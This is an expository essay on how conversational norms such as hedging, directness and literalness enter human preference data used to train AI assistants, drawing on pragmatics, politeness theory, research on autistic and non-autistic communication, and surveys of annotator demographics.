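# Whose conversational norms end up encoded in human preference data

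## Conversational norms and how human judgments train an assistant

Conversational norms are shared expectations about how people should say something, as distinct from whether it is true or useful. They cover how plainly to refuse a request, how much praise to put before a criticism, how much doubt to voice and how literally to take a question. AI assistants built on large language models also follow such norms, and they learn some of them from preference data, records of which of two or more replies to the same message a person judged better. The people who make these judgments, called annotators, include paid workers, volunteers and ordinary users who vote on the replies they receive.

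A user asks an assistant with access to a folder of documents, "Can you delete the old drafts?" The user may be asking whether the assistant is able to delete files, or may be politely telling it to delete them. Suppose the assistant can delete files, the folder holds twelve old drafts, and the March draft contains a section missing from the final version. Many replies would be consistent with these facts.

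| What varies | One reply | Another reply |
|---|---|---|
| Literalness: how closely a speaker or listener keeps to what the words say | "Yes, I can delete files in this folder." | "Yes. Shall I delete all twelve now?" |
| Directness: stating a point or leaving it to implication | "Keep the March draft. It has a section the final version lacks." | "The March draft has a section the final version lacks." |
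| Affirmation: wording that endorses, praises or reassures the user | "The folder holds twelve old drafts." | "Great idea to tidy up! The folder holds twelve old drafts." |
| Hedging: wording that marks doubt or softens a claim | "The March draft has a section the final version lacks." | "I think the March draft may have a section the final version lacks." |

No reply in the table misreports the folder. The hedged one comes closest, since it expresses doubt that the facts don't warrant. But many readers would take "I think" as courtesy, while others would take it as doubt and check the folder.

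### How listeners get from words to meanings

The standard account of these further meanings comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who set it out in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice observed that conversation is usually cooperative to some degree, and that listeners expect each contribution to serve the conversation's purpose. He called this the cooperative principle and divided it into maxims under four headings: Quantity (give as much information as the exchange needs and no more), Quality (try to say what is true), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear). In one of his examples, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a driver remarks that the car is low on gas, and a passer-by answers that there is a station around the corner. The answer does not state that the station is open, but it would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver concludes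 that it is open. Grice called such a conclusion a conversational implicature. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, here by adding "but I don't know whether it is open."

The indirect reply about the March draft works the same way. It states a fact about a document and conveys the advice to keep it only as an implicature, so a reader who does not draw the inference gets the fact but not the advice. The maxims can also conflict, because a fuller answer may require claims that the speaker has too little evidence for. So two people who accept all four maxims can still disagree about which reply is better because they weigh completeness against caution differently.

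"Can you delete the old drafts?" is what philosophers call an indirect speech act. Searle (1979), in *Indirect speech acts*, explains that the speaker means what the sentence says and also something more. "I want you to do it" states a wish, but it is mainly a request. Lepore and Stone, in *Explicit Indirection*, give two natural replies to the stock example, "Can you pass the salt?" The reply "No, sorry, I can't reach it" answers the question about ability, while "Of course. Here it is" answers the question and grants the request.

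Small differences in wording affect how often people respond to the literal question in a request. In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979), a caller telephoned 950 merchants in the San Francisco area and made one ordinary request of each. In one experiment, she asked 150 bank clerks for the interest rate on a savings account. Of those who heard "Can you tell me…?", 84% gave only the rate and 16% said yes first. Of those who heard "Are you able to tell me…?", 34% answered the literal question, and a few of them said nothing more. Both sentences ask about the same ability, but only the first is a standard way to make a request in English.

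Clark described the listener's decision with two probabilities: *q*, the listener's estimate that the caller seriously wants an answer to the literal question, and *r*, the estimate that she also means the request. The listener answers the literal question with probability *q* and, after answering it, responds to the request with probability *r*. A listener who skips the literal question always responds to the request. An answer alone therefore has probability *q*(1 − *r*), an answer followed by the information has probability *qr*, and the information alone has probability 1 − *q*. When the caller asked 30 shops "Do you close before seven tonight?", 13% said only yes or no, 57% said yes or no and then gave the closing time, and 27% gave only the time. Excluding the few replies that fit no category, these figures give *q* = 0.72 and *r* = 0.81. When she asked "Could you tell me what time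 you close tonight?", no shop answered the literal question, so *q* was zero.

Clark also proposed that listeners take the literal question more seriously when its answer is not obvious to both sides. The evidence for this factor alone is thin. Liquor merchants answered the literal question about 16% of the time when the caller asked whether they could tell her a price and 8% of the time when she asked about closing hours, which everyone knows a shopkeeper can state, but the difference was not statistically significant. If Clark is right, "Can you delete the old drafts?" is a more serious question when put to an assistant than to a colleague, because users often do not know what an assistant can do. Context can also show which meaning is intended. A user who types the message after watching the assistant delete files for ten minutes almost certainly means it as a request.

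Relevance theory, which developed from Grice's work, puts these background assumptions at the center. *Mutual (Mis)understanding* (Williams, Wharton and Jagoe, 2021) explains that, on this theory, listeners look for the interpretation that yields the most for the least mental effort, judged against what they believe both sides take for granted. People misunderstand each other when either side wrongly thinks the other shares an assumption. If a user thinks the assistant's abilities are common knowledge, a listener who doesn't share that assumption will hear the user's request as a question.

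*Conventionalization in indirect speech acts* (2011), a review of research on autism, found that autistic people correctly interpret non-literal phrases when the phrases are conventional, as "Can you pass the salt?" is. The chapter attributes their remaining difficulties to a deficit in reading other minds, an explanation that Williams and colleagues reject. Even without that explanation, the finding suggests that the difficulty lies less in stock phrases than in implicatures that a listener has to work out afresh, such as the unstated advice about the March draft.

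Clark suggested that people phrase requests as questions about ability mainly out of politeness, because the question leaves the other person a way to decline. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, built a general theory of such choices from a detailed study of Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico), and British and American English. The theory starts from "face," a person's public self-image. People want others to like and approve of them, and they also want others not to impose on them. Positive politeness addresses the first wish through compliments and expressions of interest, and negative politeness addresses the second through hedging and indirectness.

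*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) illustrates the difference with two ways of suggesting a change to someone's work. "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal" maintains a careful distance. "I love your creativity here," followed by an invitation to build on it, is meant to build rapport. The first may seem cold to a listener who expects the second, and a listener who expects the first may miss the criticism in the second.

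Brown and Levinson claimed that the principles underlying politeness are universal. According to eLanguages' *social interaction and face*, they accepted that the content of face differs between cultures but held that the concern for it does not. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, traces the lack of an agreed definition of politeness to a constant tension between its universal and language-specific aspects. Even if Brown and Levinson are right, their claim settles little about how to train assistants, because someone must still decide how much hedging or praise a given reply should contain.

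### From one choice to a trained assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model learns from an enormous body of human writing to predict which words are likely to follow a given text. The resulting model tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful and biased ones, so developers train it further. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form of RLHF in four steps, which the message about the drafts can illustrate.

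1. The model produces two replies to "Can you delete the old drafts?" Reply A announces that the drafts are gone. Reply B confirms that the assistant can delete them and asks whether to proceed. An annotator compares the two by some criterion, such as helpfulness, and chooses A.
2. If several annotators judged the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses many thousands of such results to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score.
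4. The assistant produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

One annotator may choose reply A because the message sounded like a request. Another may read the message as a question but still choose A because they find follow-up questions tiresome. Unless the developer also collects reasons, the two choices look identical in the data. The reward model then scores replies to messages that no annotator saw, so a preference for acting over asking, learned from messages about files, can affect how the assistant handles "Could you look at my essay?"

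Some methods shorten the procedure. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning stage. The annotators' choices matter as much under DPO as in the longer procedure.

Developers also increasingly use AI judges alongside human annotators. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model ranks the replies. Coyne reports that in initial studies this performed about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost. In one form, Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them to replies. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, such as a representative one, selects the principles. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a language model to extract principles from existing human annotations, so an annotator's preference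 for reassurance could become a written rule.

### Where a norm can enter

An assistant's conversational norms can come from four sources: the pretraining text, the written instructions for annotators, the annotators' own habits, and the AI judge or the rubric (list of criteria) it applies.

Pretraining text already contains a lot of politeness. Zhao and Hawkins gave language models short scenes in which one person asks another for an opinion on a performance, and had the models choose among eight fixed answers such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible." They compared these choices with those of human participants. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the correlation with the human pattern was 0.65 before the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and 0.66 after it. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 0.66 and 0.73. On this task, most of the resemblance to human tact was in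 place before the further training. Because the models chose from fixed answers, the study did not measure how long, warm or tentative their own replies would be, and annotators could still have a large effect on those qualities.

Written instructions bring the developer's norms into preference data. For InstructGPT, an early assistant model that OpenAI described in 2022, the researchers wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Coyne quotes their description of the result: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." The researchers also favored job candidates whose rankings matched their own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement, so their preferences influenced whose habits would shape the data before labeling began.

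Instructions rarely settle questions of manner, though, so annotators fall back on their own habits. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless," but those words do not determine whether deleting the drafts or asking first is more helpful. Anthropic's researchers, also in 2022, gave even less direction. They mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter annotators by agreement. Coyne points out that vague instructions leave annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words, and suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

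Whether a developer should treat such a habit as a fault depends on the annotators' role. If their job is to extend the designers' judgment to new cases, a different sense of courtesy is an error to correct. If they supply evidence about what a community prefers, the difference is part of what the developer set out to measure. Coyne adds another role, in which annotators have some authority over the system because they represent the public, and the developer has no right to remove the difference.

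Annotators may also prefer replies unlike what they would say themselves. When Zhao and Hawkins asked 156 people to choose between human-written and machine-written feedback, people chose the machine-written version in 66% of trials. Yet when the performance under review was good, the models, all from 2024, hedged and distanced themselves more than the human writers did. Zhao and Hawkins could not explain the preference, since preferred and rejected replies used much the same politeness strategies, but they suspected that some judges just picked whichever reply sounded nicer. Preference data may therefore encode what people enjoy reading in a quick comparison, which can be quite different from how any of the dataset's annotators would talk.

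When an AI judge compares replies, it is harder to tell whose norms the preference data encodes. According to Coyne, a judge applying the principle "be considerate" gets its sense of "considerate" from its pretraining text. If the judge has been through preference training, its judgments also reflect the tastes of earlier annotators, who never saw the replies being compared.

An assistant that hedges too much could have picked up the habit from any of these sources, and its replies alone are not enough to tell which. How much of an assistant's manner comes from its annotators' own habits, and whose habits those are, matters in practice only where people's norms differ. Communication between autistic and non-autistic people is a useful test. The two groups can share a language and a city, but according to the thesis known as the double empathy problem, they can still misunderstand each other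 because their expectations differ, rather than because one group has a deficit.

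## Experiments on communication between autistic and non-autistic people

Clinicians diagnose autism from restricted or repetitive behavior and lasting difficulties with social communication. Psychologists have mostly explained the communication difficulties as a deficit in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. On this account, an autistic listener misses a hint because they fail to work out what the speaker is thinking, so the problem lies in the listener and would arise with any speaker.

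In *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that communication problems between autistic and non-autistic people arise in the interaction between them. He defined the double empathy problem as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors." Roughly, two people with different outlooks fail to adjust to each other, and the failure is worse the more their outlooks differ. He also argued that people construct the unspoken part of a conversation together as they talk, whereas psychologists tend to treat it as already there for a competent listener to read. He added that non-autistic people's guesses about an autistic person's motives are often badly wrong, and that the autistic person may find them intrusive, especially after protesting that they are mistaken.

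Milton thought the two sides bear the problem unequally. Non-autistic people run into it occasionally and find it strange, while many autistic people face it every day. He also suggested that many autistic people, because they have to get by in non-autistic society, understand it better than non-autistic people understand them.

The deficit account had a good deal of experimental support. In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) cite a systematic review in which autistic people did much worse than non-autistic people on theory-of-mind tasks, though they note that critics have found many flaws in the underlying studies. They also point out that Milton first based his idea on his own experience, anecdotal accounts and a small amount of qualitative data. Williams and colleagues urge caution about the older tests because non-autistic people do not always get near-perfect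 scores on them and autistic children seem to acquire the relevant abilities in a different order. These children seem to learn that people can hide their emotions at the stage when other children learn that people can hold false beliefs, so a test of false beliefs alone could underrate them.

The two accounts make different predictions about conversations between autistic people. If autistic people lack a general communicative skill, autistic pairs should communicate worst. If the difficulty comes from a mismatch of neurotypes (broad kinds of cognitive and social disposition, here autistic and non-autistic), autistic pairs should do about as well as non-autistic pairs, and mixed pairs should do worst.

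### What each side takes as obvious

Relevance theory traces misunderstanding to a mistaken belief that the other person shares an assumption. Williams and colleagues argue that autistic and non-autistic people can both make this mistake. A host who says "It's getting late" may wrongly assume that an autistic guest will take it as a hint to leave. Conversely, an autistic diner who says "The soup is cold" only to report a fact may get an apology from a host who assumes that people would mention it only to complain.

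Williams and colleagues suggest that these assumptions differ because autistic and non-autistic people perceive and attend to the world differently. They draw on monotropism, a theory by three autistic scholars that autistic people tend to concentrate intensely on a few interests at a time. A social cue outside that focus would carry less weight. Williams and colleagues also apply relevance theory to both speakers, whereas earlier researchers had used it to describe what autistic listeners lack.

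To look for such errors, they recorded eight autistic adults, each in three conversations about loneliness that lasted about ten minutes. One was with someone the participant knew, one with a non-autistic stranger and one with an autistic stranger. Mutual understanding was high in every kind of pairing, which the researchers had not expected. Conversations between autistic partners had better flow and rapport, and three participants seemed to communicate better in them than in their other conversations. Eight people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result suggests that people can understand each other even when their conversation is awkward.

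### Passing a story along a chain

Crompton, Ropar and colleagues measured the loss of meaning directly in a larger experiment, reported in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020). They used a diffusion chain, a controlled version of the game of telephone. They divided 72 adults into nine chains of eight, of which three were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. Everyone knew which kind of chain they were in.

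A researcher read the first person a short story about a bear on a surreal adventure, written so that listeners could not guess what came next. After the researcher left, the first person retold the story to the second, who told it to the third, and so on until the eighth person told it aloud to an empty room. The story contained 30 details, and each person's score was the number they passed on. People in non-autistic chains averaged 12.4 details and people in autistic chains 13.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. People in mixed chains averaged 8.9.

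Mixed chains lost more details, as Milton's thesis predicts, though much of the loss happened at the start. Crompton and colleagues describe a steeper decline in the mixed chains, but the estimates from their statistical model imply that the first person passed on about 20 details in a non-autistic chain and only 14 or 15 in a mixed one. By the eighth person the estimates are 4.9 and 3.4, so the gap had narrowed. The researchers also rescored each person as a percentage of what the first person in the chain had passed on. Mixed chains still did worse, averaging 52% against 59% for non-autistic chains and 64% for autistic ones, so the lower start does not explain the whole difference.

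The first person in every mixed chain was non-autistic and knew that the next person was autistic. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these tellers may have been anxious, or may have simplified the story to help. If they simplified it, the missing details would reflect a judgment about what an autistic listener could handle rather than a failure to understand. But there were only three tellers, and three people with unusually poor memories would have produced the same gap.

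Participants also rated their rapport with their neighbors in the chain on ease, enjoyment, success, friendliness and awkwardness. The researchers compared the groups with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if a difference exists than if it does not. Rapport with the person who had told them the story was lower in mixed chains than in non-autistic chains (Bayes factor 62) and autistic chains (about 6). Rapport with the person they had told it to was also lower in mixed chains than in non-autistic ones, but there was no evidence of a difference between mixed and autistic chains.

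### The larger study of 2025

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people in 54 chains of up to six, at the universities of Edinburgh, Nottingham and Texas at Dallas. The journal accepted the hypotheses and methods in advance, so the researchers could not change them to fit the results. They wrote a new surreal story and added a factual passage on an obscure scientific subject, each with 30 details. The first person in each chain watched a video of a man reading the passage. Half the mixed chains began with an autistic person. The researchers told only about two-thirds of the participants which kind of chain they were in.

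The extra loss of detail in mixed chains did not recur. Details disappeared along every chain, as expected, but autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains did not differ significantly in how many they passed on. The data were more probable under a model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it, by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual passage. The scorers knew each chain's type, but the team expected mixed chains to do worse, so any bias would have favored finding that result.

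Unexpectedly, autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster than non-autistic chains. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in scores, and only just reached statistical significance. It did not appear for the factual passage.

The rapport results changed too. On a scale from 0 to 500, people telling the story in non-autistic chains rated their rapport about 36 points higher than tellers in mixed chains and 33 points higher than tellers in autistic chains. For listeners, the gaps were 22 and 21 points, and the second fell just short of significance. The difference between autistic and mixed chains was negligible.

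Mixed chains, in which half the raters are autistic, scored as low as the autistic chains, which hints that a mismatch in neurotype reduces comfort. If autistic people simply gave lower ratings to everyone, mixed chains should have scored about midway between the autistic and non-autistic chains, but the margin of error is too wide to exclude that explanation. Knowing about the mismatch seemed to help, as listeners who knew their partner's neurotype rated rapport about 20 points higher than those who did not.

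The new study confirms that autistic people pass information to each other about as well as non-autistic people do. It does not confirm the loss of information in mixed chains, and its rapport scores show no significant advantage for autistic chains over mixed ones. Public accounts have made these results less clear. A University of Edinburgh press statement, *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate*, presented them as confirming the earlier, smaller study and reported that autistic people preferred learning from other autistic people.

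Crompton and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change. The 2025 participants varied more in age, gender, ethnicity and measured intelligence, which may have hidden the effect of neurotype. They were also younger, and younger autistic people may do more masking, the effort to hide autistic behavior to fit in. The researchers did not measure masking, so this is a guess. They also note that retelling a story is a one-way task, while real conversation requires constant adjustment. These explanations are possible, but the earlier loss may just have been chance, since the 2020 finding came from three mixed chains and the 2025 finding from eighteen.

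*Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025) used the same method with a puzzle toy made of 24 wedges. Each person had three minutes to show the next how to twist it into the shape of a dog. The mixed chains again did no worse than the others. Wilks and colleagues suggest that differences in style may matter less in a task that uses less language. That could explain the puzzle result but not the result for the stories. The two studies recruited at the same three sites over much the same period, and their autistic groups match in size and average age. They probably tested the same people, so the puzzle result is not an independent replication.

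### How observers judge autistic speakers

The chain experiments asked people about conversations they had taken part in. Paid annotators often judge conversations they did not take part in, so studies of observers are a closer comparison. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) showed 102 non-autistic students videos of two male strangers getting to know each other in five-minute conversations. Each student watched only one kind of pairing and did not know which speakers were autistic. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 8.

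| What the students rated | Two non-autistic men | One autistic, one non-autistic | Two autistic men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own enjoyment of the conversation | 4.83 | 3.90 | 4.17 |
| Smoothness | 5.13 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Awkwardness | 3.79 | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| Intimacy | 3.17 | 2.88 | 3.14 |
| How much the men disclosed | 5.32 | 4.50 | 4.74 |

The students rated mixed conversations worst in every row, but the differences in awkwardness and intimacy were small enough to be due to chance. For enjoyment and smoothness, they rated mixed conversations significantly below non-autistic ones, and no other comparison was significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that non-autistic observers favor conversations between non-autistic people, but much weaker evidence that they see something especially wrong with mixed ones.

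Two further findings in the paper bear on annotation. The men's conversation partners tended to judge autistic speakers more favorably than did the students, who were outside the conversations. Jones and colleagues also report that the poor first impressions of autistic people found in earlier research disappear when people read only a transcript, so observers in those studies were reacting to how autistic people looked and sounded, not to their words.

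Using autistic judges would not necessarily remove the bias. To explain why they relied on participants' own ratings, Crompton and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that autistic observers also tend to rate autistic adults in videos less favorably than they rate non-autistic adults. They warn that machine-learning tools can reproduce the same bias.

Outside observers may also misjudge rapport because they look for the wrong signs. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* coded the behavior of 63 participants in videos of the 2020 chains. According to a summary by de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) in *Communication in Autistic Adults*, higher rapport was associated with more eye contact and small acknowledgments such as "mm-hm" in non-autistic pairs, but with less of this behavior in autistic pairs.

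Cheang and colleagues tested something closer to empathy in the usual sense. They filmed two autistic and two non-autistic people describing events that had made them angry, afraid, happy or sad, along with a neutral event. While watching the films, 81 members of the public continuously rated how strongly the narrator was feeling the emotion, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the narrator's own. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly. The average correlation for sadness was 0.91 with non-autistic narrators and 0.86 with autistic ones, and for happiness it was 0.87 and 0.78. There was no significant difference for anger, fear or the neutral events.

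Viewers tracked autistic narrators' feelings quite well, but slightly less well than they tracked non-autistic narrators' feelings. There were only two narrators of each kind, so the gap may reflect how those four people tell a story. Cheang and colleagues had also predicted that viewers with more autistic traits would do better with autistic narrators, as a matching account implies, but they found no sign of this.

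Other experiments reviewed by Cheang and colleagues had similarly mixed results. Non-autistic viewers of short silent videos found it harder to tell what someone was reacting to, such as a joke or a compliment, when that person was autistic, even though they usually found autistic people just as expressive as non-autistic people. In another experiment, participants judged which mental states people had tried to convey by animating triangles. Non-autistic participants did better with animations by non-autistic people, while autistic participants did equally well with animations by either group. Autistic observers were as poor as non-autistic ones at recognizing autistic people's emotions from photographs of their facial expressions.

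Some of these errors may come from variety among autistic people rather than a clash between two styles. George Washington University's *GW Study Provides New Insights into How Autistic and Non-Autistic People Learn* (2026) describes research in which autistic adolescents and non-autistic adults predicted which foods and activities other adolescents liked. Both groups were less accurate about autistic adolescents, whose tastes varied more. The university offers this as new evidence for the double empathy problem. The result fits the claim that non-autistic people misjudge autistic people, but if a shared neurotype brought understanding, the autistic adolescents should have found their autistic peers easier to predict.

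### Are autistic adults more direct and literal?

Crompton and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that autistic people often communicate in a direct, literal or frank way, which non-autistic people sometimes take as rude and other autistic people welcome. This description combines claims about how autistic people interpret others, how they speak and what they like to hear. A person could be literal in one respect but not the others. The evidence is strongest for the claim about interpretation.

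De Marchena and colleagues reviewed recent research and found that autistic adults match or outperform non-autistic adults on structured tasks such as memorizing new words or defining familiar ones. They tend to struggle with inferring implied meanings, understanding metaphors and extending words to new uses. The reviewers attribute this difficulty partly to a preference for literal interpretation. Because the results vary by task, no single effect size could describe how literal autistic adults are.

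Autistic people handle stock indirect requests such as "Can you pass the salt?" well, perhaps because anyone who hears them often enough can learn what they are for. Sarcasm is harder to understand because listeners have to reject the literal meaning, often with only the speaker's tone to guide them. The 2020 diffusion-chain paper cites earlier research in which autistic people had trouble with both sarcasm and tone of voice.

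Language ability complicates comparisons between autistic and non-autistic people. According to a review by de Marchena and colleagues, autistic people's difficulty in using context persists when researchers control for general language ability, yet verbal ability is also a key predictor of how well people understand metaphors. These findings can both be true if language ability explains a large part of the difference and autism explains some of the rest. An experiment that compares autistic people with a more verbally able control group will therefore overstate the effect of autism. This risk is considerable because, in the reviewers' own research, 46% of autistic adults who were fluent enough to fill in questionnaires screened positive for developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning and using language.

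Test scores also don't always show how much effort understanding takes. One autistic person quoted in the review had memorized enough idioms to translate them instantly, but still said, "I wish people were more mindful of things that are ambiguous in communication." Someone like this would pass a test of common idioms but might still prefer a reply that didn't need translating.

The evidence on how autistic people speak is patchier. Wilks and colleagues cite research in which autistic speakers used more formal language, repeated phrases more often and acknowledged what the other person said less often. They also said "um" less, which could make them sound more certain than they are, because non-autistic speakers use "um" partly to show uncertainty. On directness, Wilks and colleagues cite a study of first impressions and an analysis of what autistic adults reported about their friends and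 families. Such accounts show that some autistic people notice the difference and care about it, but not how common it is or how much more direct the average autistic speaker is than the average non-autistic one.

Evidence about what autistic people like to hear comes largely from similar reports. According to de Marchena and colleagues, autistic people often consider it polite to ask questions that confirm a shared understanding, while non-autistic people often take the same questions as rude or as a challenge to their authority. In the earlier example, one reply to "Can you delete the old drafts?" was to ask whether to delete all twelve. Annotators who disagree about whether such a question is considerate or tiresome would train the assistant toward opposite behaviors.

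None of this describes all autistic people. The findings about directness and literalness apply mainly to fluent speakers, and vary a great deal even among them. In long-term studies of adults diagnosed in childhood, between 35% and 46% took the version of a standard assessment meant for people who do not speak in phrases. The experiments mostly leave such people out. The autistic participants in the 2025 chains had an average IQ of 118, and Jones and colleagues recruited only autistic men with an IQ of at least 90.

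### The dispute over the double empathy problem

The most detailed criticism comes from Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*. They argue that the research has a weak "derivation chain," the steps from a concept, through a way of measuring it, to a testable prediction. They find the concept itself unclear, because researchers call the problem one of empathy but define it with loose phrases about reciprocity and shared understanding, and confuse it with other abilities such as recognizing emotions. They add that some studies show autistic people struggling to empathize with each other, and warn that clinicians who apply such an uncertain theory could harm the people it is meant to help. In *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, they also object that the research concentrates on autism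 and neglects other differences that affect empathy between groups, such as gender.

*In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that the critics apply a double standard. A systematic review found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research, so the deficit account is no better defined than the double empathy hypothesis. Its measures may also be circular. If a questionnaire or observer counts eye contact as a sign of engagement, autistic people will be recorded as less empathetic, whatever they feel. Bollen and van Grunsven also defend using autistic people's testimony, which they think the critics undervalue, and argue that the deficit account has itself done harm by encouraging people to see autistic lives as lacking in empathy.

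These are serious objections to the deficit account, but they do not make Milton's thesis more precise, and one part of the reply makes it harder to test. Bollen and van Grunsven say that difficulties between autistic people arise because they grow up under non-autistic norms and get little practice in understanding each other. This may well be true, but studies of autistic pairs can no longer test the thesis if getting on well counts as support and struggling does not count against it.

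The diffusion chains illustrate the critics' complaint about measurement, because someone can remember many details of a story without knowing how the storyteller feels. Researchers who took the loss in 2020 as evidence for the double empathy problem should take its absence in 2025 as evidence against the theory, at least for this kind of task. If they decide instead that retelling a story is a poor measure of mutual understanding, then the 2020 result is weaker evidence too. Several kinds of study still support the narrower claim that non-autistic people tend to feel more comfortable with other non-autistic people and to judge autistic people less favorably, even when communication succeeds.

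Vogeley, Wünsche and Jording (2026), in *The social self*, propose a more specific mechanism, "double invisibility." Non-autistic people constantly produce and expect glances, gestures and changes of tone, while autistic people produce and expect fewer of these signals, and neither group notices doing so. If this is the main source of communication trouble, much of the trouble should disappear in writing, where people can't see or hear each other. Vogeley and colleagues note that text can spare people from combining many signals at once, but that losing those signals can create new ambiguities.

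### A blunt reply beside a softened one

Suppose a non-autistic annotator compares two replies to a user who has shared a cover letter. One reads, "The second paragraph repeats the first. Cut it." The other reads, "This is a strong letter. You might consider whether the second paragraph overlaps a little with the first." The research suggests the annotator will tend to prefer the softer reply, because non-autistic people sometimes take directness as rudeness and rate conversations in their own group's style more highly.

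If the 2025 chains are a guide, an annotator's choice between two replies may have little to do with how well either informs the user. In that experiment, reported rapport varied with who was in the chain, while the amount of information passed on stayed about the same. A record of that choice would capture differences in rapport but not in how much information the replies convey. A reward model trained on many such choices could learn to penalize a direct style that works just as well.

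The blunt reply might work better for some readers. Someone who takes the softened reply at face value would think that the letter is strong and the overlap is slight, and may leave the paragraph in. The evidence on literal interpretation suggests that more autistic than non-autistic readers would do so, and that an autistic annotator might choose the blunt reply because it is clearer. But some autistic annotators would choose the softened reply too, since autistic observers have also rated autistic speakers less favorably, and many autistic people have spent years learning to soften what they say.

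Applying these experiments to preference data requires inference, because the participants judged people and conversations rather than choosing between written replies. The transcript finding is the main reason to expect a weaker effect for written replies. If observers stop judging autistic speakers harshly when they can only read the words, then the wording did not cause the harsh judgments, and an annotator reading a blunt reply sees only the wording. But people getting to know a stranger have little reason to criticize each other's work, so those transcripts may have contained few remarks as blunt as "Cut it."

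## Surveys of who the annotators are and how far background predicts judgment

Non-autistic annotators may tend to prefer the softened comment on a cover letter. A dataset would reflect that tendency only if non-autistic annotators made most of its judgments and their background affected their choices. Developers published some facts about their annotators in 2022 and have published very little since. Researchers have tested the link between background and choice in a few datasets, with mixed but mostly modest results.

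### Who the annotators were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of the contractors answered. Anthropic collected its HH-RLHF dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from workers on Upwork and on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. About 30 "select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks. A larger general group mostly tried to provoke harmful replies.

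| | InstructGPT contractors | HH-RLHF select workers | HH-RLHF general workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered the survey | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Men / women | 50% / 44% | 54% / 46% | 47% / 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| Largest ethnic group | Southeast Asian, 53% | White, 68% | White, 82% |
| Country | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% | US (MTurk workers) | US |

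These two pools are the best documented of those behind early commercial assistants, and they have little in common except education. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, yet most of the contractors who answered the survey came from outside the English-speaking West. The published results do not include first language, so readers cannot tell from them how many contractors were judging courtesy in a second language. OpenAI's pools also changed over time, since the annotators for an earlier project were more likely to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

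The percentages are based on very few people. Each respondent to the InstructGPT survey accounts for about five percentage points, and about half the contractors did not respond. At Anthropic, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data early in the project. Later, MTurk workers made up about half of the select group but usually supplied 80–85% of its comparisons each week, so about 15 people did most of the judging. With so few people, one prolific worker's preference for reassuring replies could affect the data more than any difference between countries.

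Other datasets rely on volunteers and ordinary users. Volunteers built OpenAssistant, an open dataset released in 2023. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes both its annotators and those of HH-RLHF as unrepresentative. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' replies. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) says that Chatbot Arena's voters come from a narrow community and mostly bring coding and other practical tasks, and contrasts the site with datasets that collect contributors' demographics.

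Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to fill some of these gaps. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform for research participants. They included UK and US samples matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 national studies and balanced each by gender where they could. The overall sample still skews White, Western and educated. Each participant filled in a detailed survey, then talked with several of 21 language models and scored their replies from 1 to 100.

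When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to both datasets, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with PRISM's participants than with Chatbot Arena's voters, while some open models did better. The two groups also talked about different things, because PRISM's researchers encouraged people to raise values and controversies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the people from the effect of their topics.

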